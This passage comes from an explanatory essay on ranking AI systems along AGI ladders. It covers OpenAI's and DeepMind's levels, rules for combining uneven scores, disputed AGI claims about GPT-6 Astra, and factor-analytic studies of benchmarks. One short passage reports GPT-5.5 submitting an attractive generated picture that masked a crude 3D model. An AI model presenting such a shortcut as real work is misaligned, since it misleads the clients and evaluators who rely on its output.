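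A system can't skip a lower-level skill that a higher-level task requires, even if people find that skill easy. Making a professional-quality game usually involves playing it to see whether it works, so an agent that can't playtest will struggle with the whole project. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents that could not check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development, where checking means looking at or interacting with the result.

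### Uneven training

Developers put more effort into some abilities than others. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, names code and video creation as areas of focus. How easy an ability is to grade probably matters too. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often include only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on these benchmarks. Models are therefore likely to get more practice at abilities that a computer can score than at those that need a person's judgement.

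Leading models from different companies have different strengths. Epoch AI, a research group, combines benchmark results into an overall index and separate ones for mathematics and software engineering. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167, so neither model leads in both. If a scale placed software engineering one level below mathematics and required a score of 166 for each, Astra would reach the higher level without the lower one. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall across 11 commercially valuable fields but called it bad at software engineering. The scores don't establish whether training choices caused these differences, though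 that is a natural explanation.

Training a system in a higher ability also teaches it any lower ability that the higher one uses constantly. For example, a model that learns to write working programs must also learn the grammar of a programming language. Uneven training therefore leads a system to skip a level only where the higher task makes little use of the lower ability.

### Other routes to the same result

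An AI system may get a result without the ability a person would use. It can recall a published solution instead of working one out, search for the answer, or hand part of the job to a tool. It can also try many times, which probably explains much of why innovation might come before independent work.

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of finding a particular proof on each independent attempt, and a computer can check every attempt. The chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. Suppose also that an agent has a project with 100 steps, gets each step right 98% of the time and cannot undo mistakes. Its chance of finishing without an error is 0.98^100, or about 13%. The model is therefore more likely to find the proof than the agent is to finish the project without an error, even though the model's success rate per attempt is much lower than the agent's success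 rate per step.

Real agents can catch some of their mistakes. In the Center for AI Safety's tests for the Remote Labor Index, a second agent reviewed each submission as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised its work until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. This improved the results. However, the approach depends on a critic that can recognize good work, and AI is still an unreliable judge of these projects. The Center's automated judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's submissions, whereas people passed 6.25%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 18.8% and 8.33%. This problem doesn't arise when a model writes mathematical proofs in a form that a computer can check.

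Some shortcuts only appear to work. In one project, the task was to make realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made an attractive picture with an image generator, but its 3D model of the room was crude and malformed. Anyone who saw only the picture would have credited GPT-5.5 with a 3D modeling ability it had not shown.

Such shortcuts fail when the result can't be produced without the lower ability. A system needs some accurate representation of a building to show it consistently from several angles. In 2025, some agents submitted sets of pictures in which the same house changed appearance from one view to the next.

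### Levels that describe different kinds of thing

OpenAI's list mixes several kinds of description. "Chatbot" describes how people use a system, "reasoner" an ability, "agent" a way of working, "innovator" a kind of result, and "organization" a role that usually takes many people. A laboratory can turn a reasoner into an agent by connecting it to a browser and giving it permission to act, and can reverse the change by removing both. This is one reason Morris and colleagues measure autonomy separately from capability.

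A model's score for independent work depends partly on the tools it is given. When Mazeika and colleagues tested GPT-5, it completed 1.7% of projects through a command line but only 0.8% when it had to operate a computer through the screen. That is about four projects versus two, so the difference could be due to chance. In later tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each model more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project, so that a poor setup would not hide what the model could do.

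One level can still require another of a different kind if its description includes the other's. Running an organization involves acting for days or weeks at a time, so an AI that did all the work of an organization (Level 5) would also meet Bloomberg's description of an agent (Level 3). It would not need to reach Level 4, because an organization such as a grocery store can operate for decades without inventing anything.

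### A hierarchy built from failures

Another way to look for prerequisites is to watch where agents fail. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) gave models 150 customer-support tasks at a simulated online shop for computer parts and sorted the failures into five levels.

| Level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| 1: Tool use | Nova 1 Pro entered "gold", a type of membership, as a customer's ID |
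| 2: Planning | Two models entered a product's name where the tool needed its ID, without looking up the ID first |
| 3: Adaptability | Three models searched for "Vortex Labs", missed the database's "VortexLabs", and reported that the shop did not carry the cards |
| 4: Groundedness (keeping to the facts at hand) | Kimi K2 Turbo searched for orders from 2024 when the task said 2025 |
| 5: Common-sense reasoning | GPT-5 did not recognize a request for a refund on a delivered package as a return |

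Weaker models failed mostly at Levels 1 and 2, and the strongest mostly at Levels 4 and 5. GPT-5.2 did best, completing 61% of the tasks. This pattern of failures looks much like a cumulative scale, though Ritchie and colleagues say development is "not strictly linear", because the capabilities overlap and improve in parallel. They add that even frontier models occasionally make basic errors with tools. An ability at one level can also partly make up for a weakness at another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 once invented a customer's email address, a Level 4 failure. When the search failed, it recovered by trying other details, a Level 3 skill.

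The method makes an orderly result more likely. A model that can't use the tools fails before its common sense matters, so a weak model with excellent common sense would look the same as one with none. Common sense may not depend on tool use, even though a model needs the tools to show it in this shop. Researchers could separate the two by giving weak models the correct search results and testing only what they infer from them. Ritchie and colleagues left counting the failures at each level to future work, and without those counts nobody can calculate how well their hierarchy fits.

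### OpenAI's levels in late 2026

By late 2026, AI systems had results that bear on all five of OpenAI's levels. A fair test must use one system's results, because combining the best results of several could hide a skipped level. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good case because it has results on both innovation and independent work.

| Level | Short definition | Bloomberg's description |
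|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | met | met |
| 2: Reasoners | met | met |
| 3: Agents | met | depends on the pass mark |
| 4: Innovators | met | met |
| 5: Organizations | not shown | not shown |

Levels 1 and 2 are not in serious doubt. Before its release, Fable 5.2 formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it so that a computer can check every step. According to Anthropic, the model also solved two open problems in black hole physics. If solving an open problem counts as an innovation, this meets Level 4 under either wording, since neither requires the system to choose the problem itself. GPT-6 Astra has also helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. In September, *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) described an AI's "apparent" cracking of one of the most famous such problems, which caused controversy.

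Current models clearly meet the short definition of Level 3, which is systems that can take actions. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. Bloomberg's description of Level 3 is much more demanding, since it involves acting on a user's behalf for several days. The Remote Labor Index is a reasonable test of that description because its average project took a person about 29 hours.

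The best agent in October 2025, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. The judges found poor quality in 46% of the AI submissions they reviewed, and 36% were incomplete. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, partly because of better equipment, and in November Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%. OpenAI's definitions don't specify what share of projects an agent must complete to reach Level 3, so it is unclear whether 41.3% is enough.

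| Share required for Level 3 | Manus, October 2025 (2.5%) | GPT-6 Astra (about 21%) | Claude Fable 5.2 (41.3%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | pass | pass | pass |
| 10% | fail | pass | pass |
| 25% | fail | fail | pass |
| 50% | fail | fail | fail |

With a pass mark of 10%, Astra and Fable 5.2 both fit the ladder and sit at Level 4. At 25%, Fable 5.2 still fits but Astra skips Level 3. At 50%, both skip it, which makes them examples of the critic's innovator that cannot work independently. No pass mark is the natural choice. A client who can check work quickly may find an agent useful if it succeeds 40% of the time, while one who can't check it needs a success rate close to 100%. Level 3 involves acting on a user's behalf for several days, which suggests that the user is not checking much and is a reason to set a high pass mark.

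The two levels also apply different standards. A system can show that it innovates, as Level 4 requires, by solving one open problem, even if it fails on many others, but Level 3 requires it to succeed at most of its work. If one success were enough for Level 3, Manus would have qualified in October 2025 with about six projects. If Level 4 required a system to solve half of the open problems it was given, current models might well fail. Some of the apparent gap between innovation and independent work therefore comes from comparing a system's best result in innovation with its typical result in independent work.

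A pass mark also applies within each task. Hong and colleagues tested models on work that Epoch's own staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on the scoring rubrics, but Epoch would have rejected their work on every task or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. The same work could score 65% when graded by rubric and zero when graded by pass mark. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, met the standard for employees. This is partly because Hong and colleagues had removed a basic chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do in one try.

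Agents would get a better grade on other tests. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% on multi-hour tasks in investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. An evaluator who used this test with a pass mark of 50% would conclude that AI had reached Level 3. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, warn against reading too much into high scores on this test or the Remote Labor Index, because both use well-defined and fairly self-contained tasks. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence that AI had reached Level 5.

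Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, came closer to testing Level 5. He asked Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time each month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sales representatives about parks and water projects before bidding opens. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan, but he stopped before launch, partly because he worried that the business would give customers poor value for their money. He concluded that AI probably cannot yet run a business consistently on its own.

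He calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". AGI here means as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. This excludes most jobs, since computer work is only one part of them. He had used "Jagged AGI" in April 2025, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), for models that were superhuman at some tasks and unreliable at others. By November 2026 he thought the unevenness no longer consisted of simple errors or made-up facts and had become harder to describe.

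One of Mollick's examples suggests that models still miss problems in their own work. He asked Fable 5.2 to recreate a difficult literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. Its first version was accurate but joyless, and the second was a children's game about ringing bells. The model fixed each problem within minutes of being told, but it did not notice any of them itself. Mollick wasn't sure whether to blame its taste or his own instructions. He had written in September that leading models could reliably do weeks of human work "when properly guided". If so, the main obstacle to Level 3 is now working without someone to point out what is wrong, rather than the length of the job.

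## Rules that give an uneven system a single level

Whether Claude Fable 5.2 counts as an agent depends on the share of projects it must complete, which is a choice about one ability. A ladder for general systems needs a further choice, because someone has to combine many abilities into one level. There are four simple rules for doing so:

- **minimum**: the level the system reaches on its weakest task;
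- **most tasks**: the highest level it reaches on more than half of the tasks;
- **average**: the level that matches its mean score;
- **highest anywhere**: the level it reaches on its best task.

Suppose two invented systems take five tests, and evaluators express each score as a percentile among skilled adults.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 99 | 97 | 95 | 40 | 20 |
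| System B | 60 | 60 | 60 | 55 | 55 |

On DeepMind's ladder, Competent starts at the 50th percentile, Expert at the 90th and Exceptional at the 99th.

| Rule | System A | System B | Ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 20: below Competent | 55: Competent | B |
| Most tasks | 95: Expert | 60: Competent | A |
| Average | 70.2: Competent | 58: Competent | same level, though A has the higher score |
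| Highest anywhere | 99: Exceptional | 60: Competent | A |

A gets a different level under each rule, while B is Competent under all four. The choice of rule hardly matters for a system with an even profile, but it can determine the level of an uneven one.

The minimum suits work in which every part has to succeed, but it ignores progress on every task except the weakest. If A improved from 40 to 90 on Task 4, its minimum would still be 20. The rule also becomes harsher as evaluators add tests, since another test can lower the minimum but never raise it. If a system is good enough at 20 tasks, but each test has an independent 5% chance of failing it by mistake, it would pass all 20 only about 36% of the time.

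If a system is rated by the highest level it reaches on any test, adding tests can raise its rating but never lower it. AlphaFold does only one task, predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence, and does it better than the world's top scientists. Morris and colleagues rate it Superhuman, but only as a narrow system. Under a rule that ignored breadth, AlphaFold would be a superintelligence. The rule is more useful when one strong ability is enough to matter, as with some safety thresholds.

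An average rises with progress on any task, but averaging percentiles treats equal differences in percentile as equal differences in skill. If skill follows a bell curve, going from the 94th percentile to the 99th takes about six times as much improvement as going from the 50th to the 55th. Averaging skill rather than percentiles would move A from the 70th percentile to about the 83rd and leave B at the 58th.

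### How many tasks are "most"?

Under DeepMind's rule, the result for A depends heavily on what "most" means.

| Tasks on which a system must reach the level | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Exceptional | Competent |
| 2 of 5 | Expert | Competent |
| 3 of 5 | Expert | Competent |
| 4 of 5 | below Competent | Competent |
| 5 of 5 | below Competent | Competent |

The top row gives each system's highest level on any task, and the bottom row gives its lowest. Morris and colleagues expected the required share of tasks to be very high, for example 90%, but probably not 100%, because people have general intelligence but don't perform consistently at every task. With only five tasks, 90% means all five, so A would fall from Expert to below Competent and B would rank above it.

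They also left open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. Because nobody can list everything a general system might do, they wanted a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks. Adding tasks can change a system's level even if the system stays the same. Suppose a designer splits Task 5 into three similar tests, and both systems score the same on each as they did on the original. A is then at the 90th percentile on only three of the seven tests, so it drops from Expert to below Competent. Its average falls from 70.2 to 55.9, just below B's 57.1.

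Counting tasks also means that a small drop in score can lower a system's level when a larger drop does not. A would lose a level if its score on Task 3 fell from 95 to 89, but it would keep its level if its score on Task 5 fell from 20 to 0, even though the second drop could make it useless for some jobs.

### When the rule does not matter

A sensible rule should at least never lower a system's result when the system gets better at one task and no worse at the others. All four rules meet this condition, and any rule that meets it will never rank a system above one that dominates it. For example, a third system, C, scores 99, 97, 95, 60 and 60, so it dominates both A and B. Raising A's score from 40 to 60 on Task 4, and then from 20 to 60 on Task 5, gives A the same scores as C. Neither step can lower A's result, so no sensible rule can rank A above C. Some rules do produce ties, such as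 "most tasks", which rates both A and C as Expert.

A scoring rule can easily, by accident, lower a system's score when the system improves. For example, an evaluator who wanted to discourage unevenness might subtract the standard deviation, a measure of spread, from the average. A system that scored 60 on all five tasks would then have a final score of 60. If it improved to 100 on one task, its average would rise to 68, but its standard deviation would rise from 0 to 16, so its final score would fall to 52.

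When neither system dominates the other, their ranking depends on how the tasks are weighted. A leads B by an average of 37 points on the first three tasks, and B leads A by an average of 25 on the last two. With equal weights within each group, A has the higher weighted average if the first three tasks carry more than about 40% of the total weight. Weighting all five tasks equally gives the first three 60%, so A ranks first. An employer who cares mostly about Tasks 4 and 5 could reasonably choose weights that put B first. Whenever each system is better at some task, an evaluator can rank either one first by putting nearly all the weight on a task it wins.

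### An average of ten domains

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and 32 colleagues, averages a system's scores in ten domains. To count as AGI under its definition, an AI must have mental abilities at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. These are the paper's published scores for each domain, out of 10.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
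| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in every domain, so no sensible rule ranks it lower. But the size of the improvement depends on the rule. The average score rises by 30 points, while the minimum stays the same because neither model could store new long-term memories.

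The average is a compensatory rule, meaning that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. This affects reported progress but not whether a system qualifies as AGI. That requires 100%, which is as strict as an all-or-nothing test because a system needs full marks in all ten domains. Below 100%, the total can mislead. Hendrycks and his colleagues warn that a system with 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a form of amnesia that severely limited it. They recommend publishing the profile with the total, and describe their equal weights as one of many possible choices.

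Systems can also work around their weaknesses during a task, which *A Definition of AGI* calls "capability contortions". For example, a model that cannot store new memories may reread a very long record of the job so far, and one that recalls facts unreliably may look them up with a search tool. Such workarounds may make a system seem more general than it is. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and the paper predicts that it will fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

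That is a good reason to test memory separately, but a zero for memory storage may understate what a system can do with the workaround. Someone who uses an agent for an afternoon may not care whether it remembers the job or rereads its notes, though someone who wants to work with it for a year probably will. Both need to know how much the workaround lets the system do, and they can't learn that from the zero or the total.

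### Penalizing imbalance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the average lets exceptional strengths offset severe weaknesses. He replaces it with a family of averages that has one adjustable number, p. For n scores s₁ to sₙ:

M(p) = [(s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores pull the result down more. The result approaches the geometric mean (the nth root of the product of the scores) as p approaches 0, equals the harmonic mean at p = −1, and approaches the minimum as p goes to minus infinity.

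| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (p = 1) | 70.2 | 58.0 |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 47.2 | 57.9 |
| Minimum | 20 | 55 |

B's result hardly changes until the minimum, while A's falls steeply and drops below B's when p is about −0.1. How steeply a system's result falls is a useful measure of how uneven the system is.

Fourati thought the minimum too insensitive, because it changes only when the weakest domain improves, and the ordinary average too forgiving. He therefore averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24% on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with ordinary averages of 58% and 27% in his paper. His 58% for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in *A Definition of AGI*.

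Choosing the range of p means choosing how heavily to penalize weakness. On Fourati's measure, A beats B by about 59 to 58. If the range ran from −2 to 1, B would win by about 58 to 53.

Zeros cause a more serious problem, because a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. Using a thousandth would have given about 31%, even though both figures stand for practically no ability. GPT-5's low score therefore reflects an arbitrary constant as well as its poor memory. Fourati also imagines a model identical to GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would be only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its geometric mean would be about 55%.

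Fourati supports his measure by noting that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning about unfamiliar puzzles. Those scores are closer to his 24% for the model than to 58%. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common unit, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely the scores matched. Fourati concludes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence, and he suggests publishing the ordinary average along with measures of balance.

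Averages can also hide weaknesses within each domain. GPT-5's 70% for on-the-spot reasoning combines full marks for deduction, planning and understanding other minds with half marks for induction and zero for adapting to unstated rules. A rule that takes the lowest of the ten domain scores would count this domain as 70%, so the zero would affect the result only if the rule used scores for the narrower abilities instead.

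### Gates and all-or-nothing tests

In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) groups tests into families, such as reasoning, memory, tool use and social interaction, and scores an agent by its worst result in each family. To reach a level, the agent must meet that level's threshold in every family, and must still meet it when evaluators vary the tests in controlled ways. The scale runs from AAI-0, for systems that need human oversight at every step, to AAI-4, for systems that keep improving themselves across many kinds of task.

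Gates are more flexible than a plain minimum because each family can have its own threshold. An evaluator might require the 90th percentile on Tasks 1 to 3 but only the 20th on Tasks 4 and 5, so A would pass and B would fail. If the threshold were the 50th percentile on every task, B would pass and A would fail. The choice of thresholds can therefore determine which system comes out ahead, as the choice of weights can in an average, and it needs just as much justification. Chojecki's paper gives no numerical thresholds, so nobody can yet use it to place a real system. He treats the list of family scores as the main result and a single combined score as optional.

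Šprogar (2025) proposes a stricter rule in *Foundational Requirements for Artificial General Intelligence*. He sets twelve requirements for a system that learns by predicting streams of simple signals, and a system that fails any one of them is not AGI. A specialized system could meet any single requirement, he argues, but meeting all twelve would be hard without general intelligence. Passing every test would still not prove that a system was AGI, because the tests are public and a developer could build a system to pass them. No system built without knowledge of the tests has yet passed them.

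This approach guards well against overrating a specialist, but it wrongly rejects a general system that fails even one unnecessary requirement, and each added requirement increases that risk. For example, Šprogar requires that a system's inputs fully determine how its internal state changes. A system that made some of those changes at random would fail, however capable it was. He argues from the stability of biological brains that this determinism is necessary, but that is far from settling the matter for machines.

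### GPT-6 Astra under different definitions

After GPT-6 Astra was released in September 2026, people applied several of these rules to it. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, 2026). Neither Huang nor OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who spoke of "the AGI era", gave a definition or a test, according to *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026), which compared Astra's results with tests researchers had proposed over the years. People who did apply a definition reached different conclusions.

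| Definition or test | How it reaches a verdict | Result for Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Forrester, a consultancy | three criteria with fairly low bars | AGI, but "barely competent" |
| ARC-AGI-3 | one ability: learning unfamiliar games | 62.7% or 99.9%, but no claim of AGI |
| Marcus and Brundage | at least eight of ten difficult tasks | no AI known to have passed any at launch |
| *A Definition of AGI* | average of ten domains, with AGI at 100% | no published score |
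| OpenAI's charter | better than people at most economically valuable work | not shown |

The clearest "yes" came from Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. Forrester had published its criteria (learning for itself, collaborating and building tools) in August 2025, so it did not tailor them to Astra. But its first stage of AGI requires only that a system work well within a specific domain under close supervision, which leaves out most of what people usually mean by "general". Morris and colleagues also use the word "competent", but for a very different standard, since their Competent AGI has to match the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks.

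Forrester judged that Astra only just met its standard for learning, because the model loses whatever it learns when a session ends. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the lack of agreement about AGI, similarly says that Astra invents efficient notations for unfamiliar problems but cannot carry them over to the next task. If that is right, Astra would lose marks for memory storage and score below 100% under *A Definition of AGI*. The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

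ARC-AGI-3, a test run by ARC Prize, puts an agent in unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to work out the goal and rules itself. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI, and AGI Society notes that ARC Prize cautions against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI. The AI researcher Toby Walsh, quoted by the Australian Computer Society (ACS), points out that the test covers only part of general intelligence, and he doubts that there will ever be a single test for AGI, given what "general" means.

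Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of AI companies, and the policy researcher Miles Brundage set a much higher bar. They listed ten very different tasks and proposed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. In remarks at Astra's launch, reposted in *On Progress Toward AGI*, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded on any of them as far as he knew. Forrester complains that several of the tasks look more like tests of superintelligence. But some of what Marcus has asked for is now within reach. A list he published in 2022 included turning mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form, and by November 2026 Fable 5.2 had done this for Fermat's Last Theorem.

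OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous AI that does most economically valuable work better than people. Astra succeeded on about 21% of freelance projects, which is evidence that it doesn't meet that standard, though those projects are only a small sample of the economy.

AGI Society lists seven of Astra's benchmark results. One of them, on ARC-AGI-3, is either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the test's setup. With the lower score, the results range from 41.4% on AutomationBench to 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and the average is about 64%. Using the higher score raises the average by five points, to 69%. These percentages do not compare Astra with people, so none of them gives it a level on DeepMind's ladder.

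AGI Society also cautions against giving one system credit for another's work. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra formalized and checked it. Crediting Astra with producing the proof would apply the "highest anywhere" rule across a whole company.

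Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that better systems will not settle the dispute over whether AGI has arrived, because definitions of AGI value different things. This is more convincing than 虎嗅网's argument that the dispute itself shows AGI has not arrived, since people would stop arguing once a system had truly reached it. They would stop only if they all used the same definition. Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic one needed evidence about AI replacing workers. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and he did all the scoring himself, but the verdicts on Astra split in much the same way.

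### Is a single level worth having?

Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and setting clear criteria in policy. A list of ten scores is hard to remember and harder to put in a law. Employers and regulators would also still have to weigh a system's strengths against its weaknesses when deciding whether to use or allow it. A published rule for combining the scores lets other people check the result and dispute the weights, which outsiders may never learn if officials make the judgement informally.

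A fixed level can also let outsiders check whether a developer has kept a promise to take some action at Level 3, provided that the developer set the rule in advance and someone else applies it. A developer that can choose its rule after seeing the scores could call A either Exceptional or below Competent. Aguilera Briones recommends asking who wrote a definition, who profits from a particular verdict, who certifies the result and who may revise the threshold.

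OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft shows the risk of attaching consequences to a single verdict. The contract once included the arrival of AGI as a trigger. The companies reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit. Profit is easy to measure but reveals little about capability. *A Definition of AGI* points out that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. The companies later replaced the trigger with a fixed term. When reporters asked in September whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that AGI no longer had a contractual role and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as Siegler recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).

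The strongest objection to a single level is that it hides the weakness a user most needs to know about. It may also influence what developers choose to improve. Under the ten-domain average, a developer could add seven points to GPT-5's total by making it faster while leaving its memory score at zero. Under a minimum rule, developers would put all their effort into memory, even if users would gain more from better vision.

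Publishing the profile next to the level deals with much of this, but many readers will look only at the level, so evaluators could also state which levels the other common rules would give. They would describe B as "Competent under every rule" and A as "from below Competent to Exceptional", so anyone thinking of relying on A would know to look at its separate scores.

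## How well one scale ranks AI models against each other

Someone has to choose the weights for an average or the thresholds for a gate, and the choice matters most when AI models do well on some tests and poorly on others. If models that do well on one test nearly always do well on the rest, almost any choice of weights gives the same ranking. Psychologists use factor analysis and item response theory to measure how closely a set of scores fits this pattern, and researchers now apply both methods to AI.

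### Factor analysis

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability was the reason. Factor analysis expresses this idea as an equation, in which each score has two parts:

score = (loading × general factor) + a part specific to that test

The general factor is a single statistical dimension that all the tests share. Each test has a loading, which measures how closely its scores follow the factor. When all scores are on a common scale, a test with a loading of 1 measures only the factor, and a test with a loading of 0 is unrelated to it.

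Suppose three tests have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their specific parts are unrelated. The correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings, which gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56. An analyst starts with the correlations and looks for the loadings that best reproduce them. The square of a loading is the share of a test's variance (a measure of spread) that the general factor accounts for. Here the shares are 81%, 64% and 49%, for an average of 65%.

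Sometimes one factor can't reproduce the correlations between tests. For example, two coding tests may correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings predict, and the analyst may then add a coding factor. To decide how many factors to keep, analysts often use parallel analysis, in which they keep only the factors that are larger than those usually found in random data of the same size.

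Many studies of AI use a close relative, principal component analysis. It looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the total variance as possible, then for a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. If k tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, the first component captures this share of the variance:

[1 + (k − 1) × r] ÷ k

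If every pair of ten tests has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component captures 73% of the variance. This share is largely another way of stating the average correlation. It also depends on the number of tests, because the first component of four unrelated tests would still capture at least a quarter of the variance.

### One factor or several

Early studies of language models reached different answers. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks and settled on three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (the ability to predict the next piece of a text). Together they explained 82% of the variance. But 29 models are few for an analysis of this size, and the three-factor solution fitted the data poorly by the usual statistics.

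Their results for instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, are harder to reconcile with a single scale. Tuned models tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and worse at language modelling (−0.50). If the tuning caused both differences, a developer can raise one ability and lower another in the same step. But the tuned and untuned models also differed in other ways, so the correlations don't establish that tuning was the cause.

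In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed a much larger sample, 591 models that had all taken the same 12 tests. Scores on every pair of tests were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. In people, the general factor usually accounts for 40% to 50%.

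This doesn't necessarily mean that AI models have a more unified intelligence than people do. The AI tests had a median of 300 questions, so lucky guesses and slips mostly averaged out. When Ilić and Gignac looked only at the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests also covered a narrower range of abilities than a full human test battery, with nothing on spatial ability. And a single factor fitted the scores poorly. To get an acceptable fit, they had to add a weaker factor for knowledge and reading, as well as links between three pairs of very similar tests.

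More recent models also give a strong first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) examined 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 12 benchmarks in July 2026, using 96 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The first principal component captured 79% of the variance, and parallel analysis again supported a single factor. Both studies took their scores from the same leaderboard, run by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

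The first component explains less of the variance when the benchmarks are more varied. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* included tests of video understanding, computer use and playing a factory-building game. The first component explained only about half the variance, though it gave every benchmark a positive weight. Few models had scores on every test, so Epoch had to estimate the missing ones, which makes the exact share less certain.

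Epoch's second component was weak and, in a parallel analysis, on the borderline of what chance could produce. It separated models that were good at acting as agents from those that were good at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch named it "Claudiness" because the five models at the agent end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five at the other end were all from OpenAI.

Epoch AI also used rank correlations to measure how similarly pairs of benchmarks order the models. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. If mathematics and coding were largely separate abilities, the gap should be much wider.

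### Item response theory and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Factor analysis works best when every model has taken every test, which is rare in AI. Developers stop reporting old benchmarks once their models score close to 100%, and older models are seldom tested on new ones. Schools have a similar problem when students sit different exams. A score of 60% on a hard exam may be better than 80% on an easy one, but a school can't tell from the two scores alone. If enough other students have sat both exams, the school can use their results to work out how much harder one is.

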